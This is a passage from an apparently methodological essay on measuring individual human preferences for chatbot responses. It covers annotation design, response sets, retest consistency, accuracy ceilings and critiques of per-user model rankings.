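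Collecting many judgments per item makes sense because with three annotators the observed share of "yes" votes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which shows only roughly how people divide. At 120 judgments per item, however, 1,000 judgments cover only about eight items. That may be enough to rank two simulated models whose faults are spread evenly over all items, but eight real requests would miss most of what people ask a chatbot.

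Pandita and Homan conclude that 1,000 judgments or fewer are often enough to account for the full distribution, with more than ten annotators per item. In their other simulations, which used a different error measure and smaller differences between the models, they needed at least 25 annotators per item even with 1,000 items, or at least 25,000 judgments. There is no standard number that suits every test, because the number depends on how small a difference testers need to detect.

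A larger limitation for studying individuals is that the simulations treat answers to different items as independent, even though the same person answered many of them. Pandita and Homan plan to model individual raters. Their results so far help researchers decide how many people should judge each item, but not how many items each person should judge.

Suppose a tester can collect 2,000 judgments. Forty people could each judge the same 40 items and then repeat 10 of them, making 50 judgments each. The 40 items could come from the same people, with each contributing one request. The table compares this design with two others that use the same number of judgments. Retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. The margins are approximate 95 percent margins, for an item that splits people evenly and a person whose true retest agreement is 80 percent.

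| Design | Margin on an item's vote share | Margin on one person's retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 10 items, no repeats | ±7 points | No estimate |
| 40 people, 40 items, 10 repeats each | ±15 points | ±25 points |
| 10 people, 100 items, all repeated | ±31 points | ±8 points |

The first design is a small opinion poll that shows how people divide on ten items, but nobody answers enough of them to reveal much about their tastes. The third design gives a good picture of ten people, but ten people are too few to represent anyone else.

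The middle design can estimate several useful things:

- It shows whether an item is contested. A true fifty-fifty split is fairly easy to tell from a split of 80 to 20.
- It gives a consensus baseline for every item. When testing predictions for one person, the tester should calculate the majority from the other 39, so that the person's own vote doesn't leak into the baseline.
- It gives the group's average retest agreement to within about 4 points, from 400 repeats. The true margin is somewhat wider, because repeats by the same person tend to resemble each other.
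- It reveals strong, general tastes. Someone who picks the shorter response on 28 of the 40 items is unlikely to be choosing at random, since a coin would do that less than 1 percent of the time. Because everyone saw the same pairs, the tester can also check whether the shorter responses were simply better.

This design can't establish how consistent any one person is. For someone who repeats eight of ten answers, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 percent, slightly wider than the table suggests. The design also can't show whether a particular answer is settled, because each person answers 30 of the items only once, and on the other 10 a random second answer would match the first half the time. It can't measure narrow tastes either. If three of the 40 items concern medical advice, a person's three answers reveal very little about what kind of medical advice they prefer.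 Repeating items within the same week also can't show whether tastes last for months.

The tester also has to decide which items people repeat. Having everyone repeat the same ten makes their consistency easier to compare. Rotating the items across people gives every item ten repeats, which shows which ones produce unstable answers. Rotation seems the better default here, because ten repeats per person are too few to rank people by consistency.

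### What people may answer

Most preference datasets record only which response a person chose. As Ryan and colleagues point out, this doesn't show whether the person cared about what the response said or how it said it. Their method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess reasons for a user's choices and keeps the guesses that help predict other choices by the same user. This is a sensible way to use existing data, but a user often supplies only 5 to 15 pairs, and a wrong guess can easily fit so few pairs by luck.

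In a new study, it is easier to ask people why they preferred a response. Ticking boxes for length, tone, accuracy and content takes a few seconds per item. People don't always know their reasons, so a ticked box is only a clue to them. A written explanation takes longer but can also help catch mistakes.

The strength of each preference is also worth recording. PRISM's 1-to-100 scores show this, and Ryan and colleagues used them to drop pairs that a user had scored almost the same. Because people use scales differently, testers should compare the gap between two scores with that person's usual gaps, or just ask whether the preference is slight or strong.

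People also need a way to decline to choose. A single "tie" button is ambiguous, because someone might press it when both responses are good, when both are bad or when they can't judge the subject. A personalized system should behave differently in each case, so each should have its own button.

Finally, people can mark every answer they find acceptable. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three annotators label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. The two most active annotators named the same main emotion 42 percent of the time, but shared at least one emotion 62 percent of the time. The second figure is higher partly because choosing more labels gives annotators more chances to match.

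Some disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in how they read a text. In one sentence, an old man exhausted by a long struggle at sea makes himself eat raw fish: "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices." One of two annotators chose disgust, anger and anticipation, in that order. The other chose anger and anticipation, and wrote in "determination". With only one label from each, the dataset would record disgust for one and anger for the other, even though both chose anger and anticipation.

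### How forced choice creates disagreement

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, offer a model of how such agreement gets lost. Their term rating indeterminacy means that a person could reasonably give an item more than one rating, because the item lacks context or the instructions are vague. The full set of ratings a person finds reasonable is their response set. An answer then comes about in three steps:

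1. The person has a stable response set, the options they would consistently accept if they were careful.
2. They may make an error when identifying it, for example by overlooking an option they would accept.
3. If the question allows only one answer, they pick one option from the set they have in mind.

For a whole group, the model writes this as

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

Here $\theta^*$ lists the share of people with each stable response set. The matrix $E$ holds the probabilities of the errors in step 2, and $F$ holds the probabilities of the picks in step 3. The result, $O$, is the share of people who choose each option, which is all an ordinary dataset records.

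In a hypothetical example, 100 people compare responses X and Y. Sixty would accept either, 30 only X and 10 only Y. Of the 60, three overlook X and three overlook Y. When people have to choose one response, the other 54 pick at random.

| | Only X | Either | Only Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people would accept | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| What they report when they can mark both | 33 | 54 | 13 |
| What they choose when they must pick one | 60 | – | 40 |

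In the forced choices, two people picked at random disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But only 6 percent of pairs really conflict, with one person accepting only X and the other only Y (2 × 0.3 × 0.1). Forced choice therefore makes conflict look eight times as common as it is. Letting people mark both lowers the figure to 8.6 percent, and the excess over 6 percent comes from the errors.

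Forced choices alone can't show how much of a split is real disagreement. If 100 people split 60 to 40 between X and Y, they might each accept only the answer they chose, or some might accept both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, forced choices can't reveal response sets (all the answers a person considers reasonable) unless the instructions tell people what to do when several answers seem reasonable. Adding an option is enough if the guidelines define it clearly, such as "Maybe" for any item where both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. Where that isn't practical, they recommend asking for the whole response set, though this may take annotators more effort.

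The model assumes that everyone with the same response set for an item is equally likely to pick each option, which can be a problem for personalization because some people consistently favor one. A system should follow the mild preference of someone who accepts both responses but always picks the shorter one when pressed, but it should ignore the habit of someone who always picks the response on the left. Neither pattern would be visible from response sets alone, so it is better to ask people both which responses they would accept and which they would prefer. Showing the responses in random order then makes it possible to detect the habit of picking the one on the left.

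### How the question changes which judge wins

Response sets also affect which LLM judge a tester trusts. Testers usually validate a judge by checking how often it matches people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues compared this with validation against response sets on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. They tested which method is better for choosing the judge that performs best in use, for example by blocking the same content that people would block.

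The LLM judges answered both forced-choice and response-set questions. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They assumed that some share of people who chose the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and tried a range of values for that share.

In the final version of their study, which tested nine commercial models as judges, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected by validation against forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version with eight judges reported a largest gap of 30 percent and gave the toxicity task as an example. On that task, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first against response sets.

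The rankings change because models differ in how they choose when two answers seem acceptable. On the fluency task, judges that picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one 10 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the model. A judge can therefore lose points for choosing differently from people even when it finds the same answers acceptable, and another can gain points for choosing as people do while differing from them about which answers are acceptable.

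The 31 percent gap is the worst case, and it comes from human response sets simulated under plausible assumptions. Real annotators might produce a smaller gap, but collecting response sets takes little enough work to be worthwhile anyway. When the researchers assumed that only 100 items had both forced choices and response sets, and used those items to estimate how the two relate, they picked judges almost as good as those picked with complete response sets. A team with a large forced-choice dataset could therefore collect response sets for only a small part of it.

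### Who should judge

Experts should check facts, but users are the best judges of matters of taste. Third parties often judge taste instead, since paying annotators is easier than reaching users. Most of the evidence on whether they can do this reliably concerns groups. Pandita and Homan describe VOICED, a dataset in which people say whether a YouTube comment offends them and whether they think it would offend people with other political leanings. Comparing these guesses with the other group's own answers shows whether one group can predict what offends another. In their analysis of VOICED and a set of toxicity ratings, political independents agreed most, both among themselves and with others. Republicans agreed least among themselves, and Democrats agreed least with other groups. An outsider's guess is therefore likely to be better for some groups than for others, and a guess about one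 Republican could be wrong even if the guess about Republicans in general was right.

The pooled design can directly test whether owners judge their own requests differently from outsiders. For each of the 40 requests, the owner and 39 outsiders judge the same two responses. The tester checks whether the owner agrees with the majority of the outsiders, and how often a typical outsider agrees with the majority of the other outsiders. If owners agree with the majority less often than outsiders do, they know or want something that outsiders miss. With 40 owners, the test can detect only a large gap. The outsiders can also answer twice, once for themselves and once as they think the owner would, which shows whether trying to take the owner's perspective helps them predict the owner's judgment.

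### Signs of a flawed dataset

Most testers will use data that someone else collected, and they should check it for problems before they treat any disagreement as a difference between people. They can start with blank answers. One of the three annotators of *The Old Man and the Sea* labeled only 184 of the 1,677 sentences and left most of the rest blank, although "no emotion" was an option. Ohman and Koufakou measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when two annotators assign exactly the same emotions. When they counted the blanks as "no emotion", this annotator scored about 0.08 with each of the others. On the 184 labeled sentences alone, the scores were 0.39 and 0.38.

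Ohman and Koufakou attribute the first figure to the annotator's lack of engagement with the task rather than a highly unusual view of Hemingway, partly because the same person had left similar gaps in other projects. The 184 sentences also seem to have been easier, since the other two annotators' agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on them, but that accounts for only a small part of the jump.

Other signs are easy to check:

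- The file has no annotator identifiers, so nobody can tell which answers came from the same person.
- Most people judged very few items. The full Chatbot Arena dataset has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half each. Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least five pairs, among other filters.
- Different people judged different kinds of item, with no overlap to link them.
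- The file doesn't record which response appeared first, so a habit of choosing the left-hand one can look like a taste.
- Annotators could declare a tie, but the file contains none. Someone has probably removed them, and with them the evidence about which preferences were weak.
- People often wrote their own answer in a box marked "other". For one sentence in the Hemingway data, an annotator chose anticipation and fear, while another left the main label empty and wrote "pessimism". If an analysis drops the written answers, as Ohman and Koufakou's models did, two people who saw nearly the same thing appear to have nothing in common.

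## Measuring how consistent each person is, and the ceiling this sets

Someone who gives a chatbot's reply 9 out of 10 on Monday may give the same reply 8 on Thursday. A tester who has only Monday's rating can't tell how much of it reflects lasting taste. Asking people to judge some items twice helps the tester find out. It also lets the tester estimate the ceiling, which is the highest score any predictor could reach given the noise in people's own answers. An accuracy of 73 percent could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on that ceiling.

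### Splitting a rating into parts

Statisticians often write a rating by person $i$ of item $j$ on occasion $t$ as a sum:

$$Y_{ijt} = m + \text{item}_j + \text{person}_i + \delta_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $m$ is the average of all ratings. The item term is how much better or worse than average everyone finds this item, and the person term is how generous this grader is in general. As in Chew and colleagues' notation, $\delta_{ij}$ is the person's lasting departure from the shared view of the item, which is the part a personalized system needs to learn. The last term, $e_{ijt}$, is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. For example, a rating of 9 might be the average of 6, plus 1 point because the reply is good, half a point because the grader is generous, 1 point because the reply contains a joke and this grader enjoys jokes, and half a point because the grader was having a good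 day.

When each person rates each item once, the data contain only the sum $\delta_{ij} + e_{ijt}$, which is 1.5 points in the example. Adding people or items doesn't separate the two terms, because each new rating has its own noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) similarly notes that we can't calculate the noise in a benchmark scored by LLM judges if each judge runs only once.

A second rating does separate them, since only the noise changes. Suppose that differences between items account for 30 percent of the variance in a set of ratings and differences in generosity for 10 percent. The remaining 60 percent looks like individual taste. Everyone then rates everything again, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.70. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, that correlation equals the share of the variance that repeats:

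$$0.30 + 0.10 + \text{Var}(\delta) = 0.70$$

| Part | Share after one rating | Share after two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Person | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Person-by-item difference | 0.60 (with noise) | 0.30 |
| Noise | (included above) | 0.30 |

Half of the apparent individuality in this example was noise. Researchers sometimes subtract the item and person averages and correlate only what remains. That would give 0.50 from the same data, so it matters which of the two correlations a paper reports.

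Psychologists who study taste in faces and art summarize such results with a beholder index, the share of the repeatable variance that is private to individuals. *Warm, lively, rough?* describes two versions. One leaves out the person term and gives 0.30/0.60, or 0.50, in the example. The other counts the person term as private taste and gives 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. Which version is right depends on whether generous graders really like everything more or just use the top of the scale. This question hardly arises when graders choose between two responses.

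Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a similar breakdown in their book *Noise*, but they treat more of the variation as error. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies their terms to doctors who outline tumors for radiation treatment. Level noise occurs when one doctor consistently draws larger outlines than another. Pattern noise occurs when doctors respond differently to particular kinds of tumor, and occasion noise comes from temporary causes such as fatigue. Hospitals want to reduce all three because the same tumor should get the same outline. A personalized system should remove only occasion noise, because the stable part of pattern noise is the personal taste it is meant to learn.

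### Noisy answers, reliable tastes

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalyzed public datasets in which people rated faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and smells. In the six datasets for which the paper gives a figure, 46 to 68 percent of the variance remained after subtracting each person's and each item's average. The 68 percent comes from 55 people who rated how pleasant hundreds of molecules smelled. They rated 20 of the molecules twice, and what remained of the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.31. So roughly 21 percent of the total variance was stable individual difference and 47 percent was noise.

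In another dataset, 60 people rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces from 1 to 5, and seven of them rated every face twice. The retest correlation of the remainders was 0.12, so a person's unusual rating of a face is a very weak predictor of how they will rate it next time.

General tastes were far more reliable, because averaging hundreds of noisy ratings cancels most of the noise. Higashi measured this with split-half reliability, dividing the items into two halves, calculating the same quantity from each and checking how well the results agree. In the face data, the two halves gave almost the same pattern of which raters had similar tastes, with a correlation of 0.975. In a dataset of artworks, where the typical person had rated 479 works, people's preference for abstract over figurative art had a correlation of 0.96 between halves.

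A system can therefore model someone's tastes very well and still often mispredict their answer about a particular item today. Split-half reliability also misses changes over time. Both halves usually come from the same period, so a mood that lasted the whole session, or a rule the person has since dropped, counts as stable.

A high split-half figure can also reflect the consistency of a group rather than that of its members. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how much people like advertisements placed in chatbot responses, reports values of 0.966 and 0.975 for its participants' combined preferences. The paper warns that these values aren't a ceiling on human performance. They show that another sample of judgments would give nearly the same overall result, which could be true even if every participant were quite inconsistent.

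### How often people repeat their answers

Retests are rare in language research. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. They then ran their own retest, in which sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks and labeled them all again two weeks later.

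| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5 percent of their answers. People were also inconsistent on the last two tasks in the table, which researchers usually regard as objective.

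On offensive language, two people disagreed with each other 31.7 percent of the time, and one person disagreed with themselves 25.6 percent of the time. By the same comparison as for the Arabic comments, noise alone would produce about four fifths of the disagreement between people. However, earlier annotators had disagreed strongly on these texts. On ordinary texts, people would probably agree more both with each other and with themselves, and the ratio might also differ.

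In a separate experiment on hate speech, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 speakers of German and English label 96 texts twice, two to eight weeks apart. Average retest agreement was 74.5 percent, but individuals ranged from 20.0 to 91.6 percent, even though everyone in the analysis had passed all the attention checks. Someone who answers at random repeats about half of their yes-or-no answers, so carelessness alone can't explain the 20 percent. Something systematic must have changed for that person between the rounds, which a tester who saw only the group average would miss.

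The majority label was more consistent than individual people's labels, staying the same for 88.4 percent of the texts. This is another reason not to infer individual consistency from a stable dataset.

Consistency also depends on what people have to decide. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the task twice over several months. The expert put the boundaries in similar places each time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth, but kappa for the names was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the naming scheme. One reader is little evidence about readers in general, but it makes sense to measure consistency separately for each kind of question, since someone may be very consistent about length and much less so about tone.

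### Designing the retest

The main difficulty is memory, because people who see an item again ten minutes later may repeat their earlier answer without judging the item afresh. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found that most earlier studies collected repeats in the same session or didn't say when they collected them. In the two studies they cite that varied the interval, consistency fell as the interval grew. In the hate speech experiment there was no sign of a further fall after two weeks, though few people returned much later. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable default, but a tester who wants to know about lasting tastes needs a longer gap as well.

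Similar items can make any one of them harder to remember. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) describes an experiment in which 110 people rated 220 photographs of European landmarks, including several of each landmark from different angles and in different light. The average and spread of the ratings stayed stable from the second to the fourth trial, but the method lost validity after more than five trials, so asking someone the same question many times isn't a good way to measure that person precisely.

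Anand ran into a technical version of the memory problem. The service that connected the study to its LLM judges had stored earlier replies and returned identical copies for 99.8 percent of the repeated requests, so the judges looked perfectly consistent even though they were rarely queried again.

When showing a pair of responses a second time, the tester should also swap left and right, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did when it had people compare model outputs. Otherwise, someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

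The repeated items should be a random sample of all the items, because repeating the ones that people disagreed about gives a misleading picture of how consistent each person is. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people rated 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Two of them rated 250 texts again after four months, and 220 of these were texts on which one person's first score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Each person's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones (0.579 and 0.419). Yet the two people's new scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, slightly higher than their original 0.627 across all 1,000 texts.

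It is odd for two people to agree with each other more than with their own earlier scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that researchers usually treat retest reliability as an upper limit on agreement between raters. How the texts were selected probably explains most of this. The 250 texts were chosen for the most extreme disagreements, so they tend to be ones on which noise happened to push people's scores apart, and fresh noise is unlikely to do the same again. They therefore make people look less consistent than they were on the full set. The annotators said they recognized some texts but didn't remember their scores, so they weren't deliberately correcting themselves.

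### The ceiling for a choice between two responses

For choices between two responses, retest agreement leads to a ceiling in a few steps. Suppose a person has a stable preference for one of them and reports it with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half. Otherwise noise makes them report the opposite. They give the same answer twice if they report the stable preference both times, with probability $p^2$, or the opposite both times, with probability $(1-p)^2$. Retest agreement is therefore

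$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The best possible predictor always predicts the person's stable preference. It is right whenever the person reports that preference, so its accuracy is $p$, and $p$ is the ceiling on accuracy.

| Retest agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |

When retest agreement is between 50 and 100 percent, the ceiling is higher than retest agreement, because a retest compares two noisy answers, while a test of a perfect predictor compares one noisy answer with a noiseless one. A model can therefore match people more often than they match themselves.

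The same holds for ratings, where the highest possible correlation with a single set of ratings is the square root of the retest correlation. A retest correlation of 0.70 allows a predictor to reach 0.84. Higashi gives an example from a task in which people arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed. The model's predictions correlated with a person's arrangements at 0.338 on average, although two sets of arrangements by the same person correlated at only 0.309. The model could do better because it also learned from many other people.

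The formula for $p$ depends on several assumptions:

- There are only two possible answers, with no ties.
- The stable preference is the same on both occasions.
- Noise on one occasion has nothing to do with noise on the other.
- The probability $p$ is the same on both occasions, and for all the people and items that the tester pools.
- The predictor can't detect the causes of the noise. If it knew that the user was in a hurry, for example, it might predict some answers that otherwise look random.

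In practice, some preferences are much firmer than others. Suppose half of the items have $p = 1$, because people are certain, and the other half have $p = 0.5$, because people don't care. Average retest agreement is then 75 percent, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85 percent. But a perfect predictor gets all of the first half right and half of the second, so its accuracy is 75 percent.

Variation in $p$ always has this effect. If we write $q = 2p - 1$, then retest agreement is $(1 + q^2)/2$ and the ceiling is $(1 + q)/2$. We can calculate the average of $q^2$ from pooled retest agreement, and the average of $q$ can't be greater than the square root of that. The formula therefore gives the highest average ceiling that the data allow. The average ceiling also can't be below retest agreement, because $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and so $q^2$ is never greater than $q$. If the other assumptions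 hold, retest agreement of 75 percent means an average ceiling between 75 and 85 percent.

The estimate is too high when people remember their earlier answers and repeat them. A person with $p = 0.8$ should repeat 68 percent of their answers. If they remember and copy 30 percent of their earlier answers, agreement rises to about 78 percent, and the formula gives a ceiling of 87 percent instead of 80 percent.

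A real change of mind has the opposite effect. Suppose $p$ is 0.9, but one preference in ten reverses between the two sessions. Agreement falls from 82 to about 76 percent, and the estimated ceiling from 90 to 86 percent. The calculation treats those reversals as noise, although a system that updated to the person's current preferences could still be right 90 percent of the time, and one that used only the old preferences would be right 82 percent of the time. Testers can look for real change by adding a third session. If people did change their minds, answers from the second and third sessions should agree more than answers from the first and third.

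### Chatbot responses with and without memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which people judged responses to their own requests. The study tested whether people prefer a chatbot that uses what it remembers about them. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to extract a profile, their preferences on about ten topics, and 100 recent queries. They could edit this information and added events from the previous month.

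For each query, the researchers picked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 at random and had it write two responses, one using nine relevant memories and one using none. A language model then selected 15 queries per person for which memory made a substantial difference. Participants saw the two responses side by side and either said which they would rather receive, and whether it was much better or slightly better, or said the two were about the same. Removing repeats and poor-quality data left 821 judgments from 87 people.

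Memory didn't help on average. When the model was instructed to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the response with memory 38.7 percent of the time and the one without it 41.9 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to use as much personal context as possible, people preferred the response with memory 34.6 percent of the time and the one without it 49.3 percent of the time.

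Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. Putting the agreement between each person's first and second choices into the formula gives the following ceilings, with approximate 95 percent intervals.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Ceiling | Interval for ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% | 50–85% |
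| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% | 72–91% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% | 68–87% |

These intervals are wide, and the true ones are wider still, because only ten people supplied the answers. Even the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but one would expect such a difference, and the researchers used it as a reason to test their models only on the 291 strong preferences. This makes the test cleaner but also easier. A working system also has to handle slight preferences, for which even a perfect predictor might be right only about 71 percent of the time.

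The study's own reward model uses a language model to score each pair of responses on features such as length, headings and whether personal assumptions were justified, then learns from people's choices how much weight to give each feature. It correctly predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences among participants whose choices it hadn't seen in training. GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge got 58.1 percent right, or 59.6 percent when given a list of criteria derived from other participants' choices. Always choosing the response without memory got 55.0 percent right.

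Under the formula's assumptions, the retest agreement of 73.9 percent is the lowest value the average ceiling could have. The researchers describe the reward model's 72.8 percent as approaching retest agreement, which could understate how much room is left for improvement. If all strong preferences were equally firm, the ceiling would be about 85 percent, and the model could still gain 12 points rather than one. Measured from the 55 percent baseline, the reward model would then have covered about 60 percent of the distance to the ceiling, and the LLM judge about 15 percent. The reward model would have covered about half the distance if the ceiling were at the top of its interval, and all of it if the ceiling were at the bottom.

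Some preferences were probably firmer than others. On the quarter of pairs where the reward model was most confident, it was right 88.8 percent of the time, which is above the estimated average ceiling. That quarter has only about 73 pairs, so luck may have helped, but it would make sense for firmness to vary. If it does, the average ceiling is below 85 percent.

The ceiling would also be higher because people could answer "about the same" on the retest, and this didn't count as agreement. If half of the 12 failures to repeat a strong preference were ties, people repeated 34 of 40 definite choices, or 85 percent, and the ceiling for definite choices would be about 92 percent.

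The researchers also identified strong preferences from the first answers only, and people may have been surer of those answers than of their second ones. For example, if 90 percent of the first answers and 80 percent of the second matched the stable preference, the two sets would agree 74 percent of the time, almost exactly what the study found. But the ceiling for predicting the first answers would then be 90 percent. A retest of 46 pairs is too small to show which of these effects is largest. The LLM judge is below even the lowest plausible ceiling, so noise in people's answers doesn't fully explain its low accuracy. It is unclear whether the reward model could still improve much.

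That question is separate from whether the reward model has learned anyone's individual taste. The model uses the same weights for everyone, and the largest ones favor longer responses and more headings. The user's memories help it judge whether a personal remark is relevant, but it never learns that one user likes such remarks and another finds them intrusive. These differences may account for some of the distance to the ceiling.

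### Do 115 people really rank chatbots differently?

Noise can also make people look more different from one another than they are. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) asked whether the usual rankings of language models suit individual users. They ranked up to 20 models separately for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in the public Chatbot Arena data. They then correlated each person's ranking with the global ranking, using only the models that person had judged. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

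Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models for each user in two ways. The Bradley–Terry method finds the model strengths that make a user's votes most likely. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote, with more points for a surprising win. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the global ranking was 0.04 by Bradley–Terry and 0.43 by Elo. They conclude that global rankings fail most users and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

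Each person's ranking rests on very few votes per model. Users had 59 different queries on average. Each vote compares two of the 20 models, so if every query produced one vote, a model would appear about six times per user. If a model wins half of its votes in the long run, its observed win rate over six votes is typically off by about 20 percentage points, enough to move it many places in the ranking. For someone with 25 votes, each model appears two or three times.

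Unreliable rankings lower correlations in a predictable way:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{user}} \times R_{\text{global}}}$$

The reliability $R$ of a ranking is the correlation it would have with a second ranking based on the same number of new votes. The global ranking uses tens of thousands of votes, so $R_{\text{global}}$ is close to 1. Even a user who agrees perfectly with the global ranking will therefore show a correlation with it of only about $\sqrt{R_{\text{user}}}$.

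We can estimate this roughly by treating a user's ranking as a list of win rates. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, six votes per model give a reliability of about 0.35. A user whose preferences exactly match the global ones would then have an average correlation of 0.59 with the global ranking. If the standard deviation is 10 points, that correlation drops to 0.44, close to the 0.43 that Gârbacea and colleagues found using Elo ratings. Their Elo result might therefore reflect real differences between users, or mostly a shortage of votes.

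The Bradley–Terry result is harder to interpret, although it looks more dramatic. When a model has won all its votes, no finite strength fits best, because a higher strength always makes the votes more likely. This happens often with so few votes. A model that wins 80 percent of the time has about a one in four chance of winning all six. When several models have won all their votes, their order depends on details of the software rather than on the user.

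Each user's Elo ratings come from that user's votes alone, which counts against Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Elo smooths individual preferences toward the aggregate while Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to them. The ratings start out equal, so they stay close together when a user has few votes, but nothing pulls them toward the global order. If they have a correlation of 0.43 with that order, the votes must partly agree with it, and the Bradley–Terry rankings of the same votes missed that agreement. The Bradley–Terry correlation of 0.04 is therefore probably due more to fitting that method to small samples than to what people want.

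The paper gives narrow confidence intervals of −0.01 to 0.10 for Bradley–Terry and 0.39 to 0.48 for Elo. These show how much the average correlation might change with a different sample of users, but not how reliable each user's ranking is. If every ranking is noisy, all the correlations tend to be too low, and adding users narrows the intervals without correcting that bias.

A split-half test within users would address the problem directly, but Gârbacea and colleagues don't report one. It needs no new data:

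1. Divide each user's votes into two random halves and rank the models from each half.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings, repeat this for many random divisions, and average the results. Call the average $h$.
3. Estimate the reliability of a ranking based on all the user's votes with the Spearman–Brown formula, $R = 2h/(1+h)$. The correction is necessary because each half has only half the votes.
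4. Divide the observed correlation with the global ranking by $\sqrt{R}$.

The Elo result would mean very different things depending on the outcome:

| Correlation between halves | Reliability of full ranking | Highest correlation to expect | True correlation implied by 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.43 | about 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Users may all share the global ranking in the first row, but they differ from it a great deal in the last. To locate individual differences, it would help to test whether one half of a user's votes predicts the other half better than the global ranking does. If so, the user has consistent preferences of their own. Because half a user's votes make a noisy ranking, the test should also check whether combining that half with the global ranking predicts the other half better than the global ranking alone.

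Gârbacea and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of consistent differences between users. They trained neural networks to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics and style of that user's queries. On 18 users held out from training, the networks' error was 35 percent lower for Elo ratings and 12 percent lower for Bradley–Terry ratings than the error from predicting the average ratings for everyone. This suggests that the differences aren't pure noise, which would be unpredictable. However, the researchers chose each network's design by its error on the same 18 users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new users.

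Even a high split-half correlation wouldn't prove that users' tastes differ. Users may favor different models just because they asked different questions, as when Ana asks about capital cities and Ben asks for cover letters. To rule that out, users would have to judge the same items.

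## Telling mistakes from real differences

If one user keeps disagreeing with others who judge the same items, a retest can show whether that person's answers are consistent, but a consistent answer can still be a mistake. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who overlooks sarcasm every time. Most existing datasets also don't include repeat judgments of the same item by the same person.

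Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence in the pattern of everyone's answers, the reasons people give, and their judgments of separate qualities such as length or accuracy. Each kind helps only if a particular assumption about people is true.

### Models with one true answer

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model needs nothing but the answers. It estimates each item's single true answer and each annotator's error rates in turn:

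1. Take the majority answer to each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with that guess to estimate their error rates.
3. Estimate the truth again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for step 3. The probability that $k$ is the true answer to item $i$ is proportional to

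$$\pi_k \prod_{m} \theta_m^{z_{im}k}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common answer $k$ is overall, $z_{im}$ is the answer annotator $m$ gave, and $\theta_m^{z_{im}k}$ is the probability that this annotator gives that answer when the true answer is $k$.

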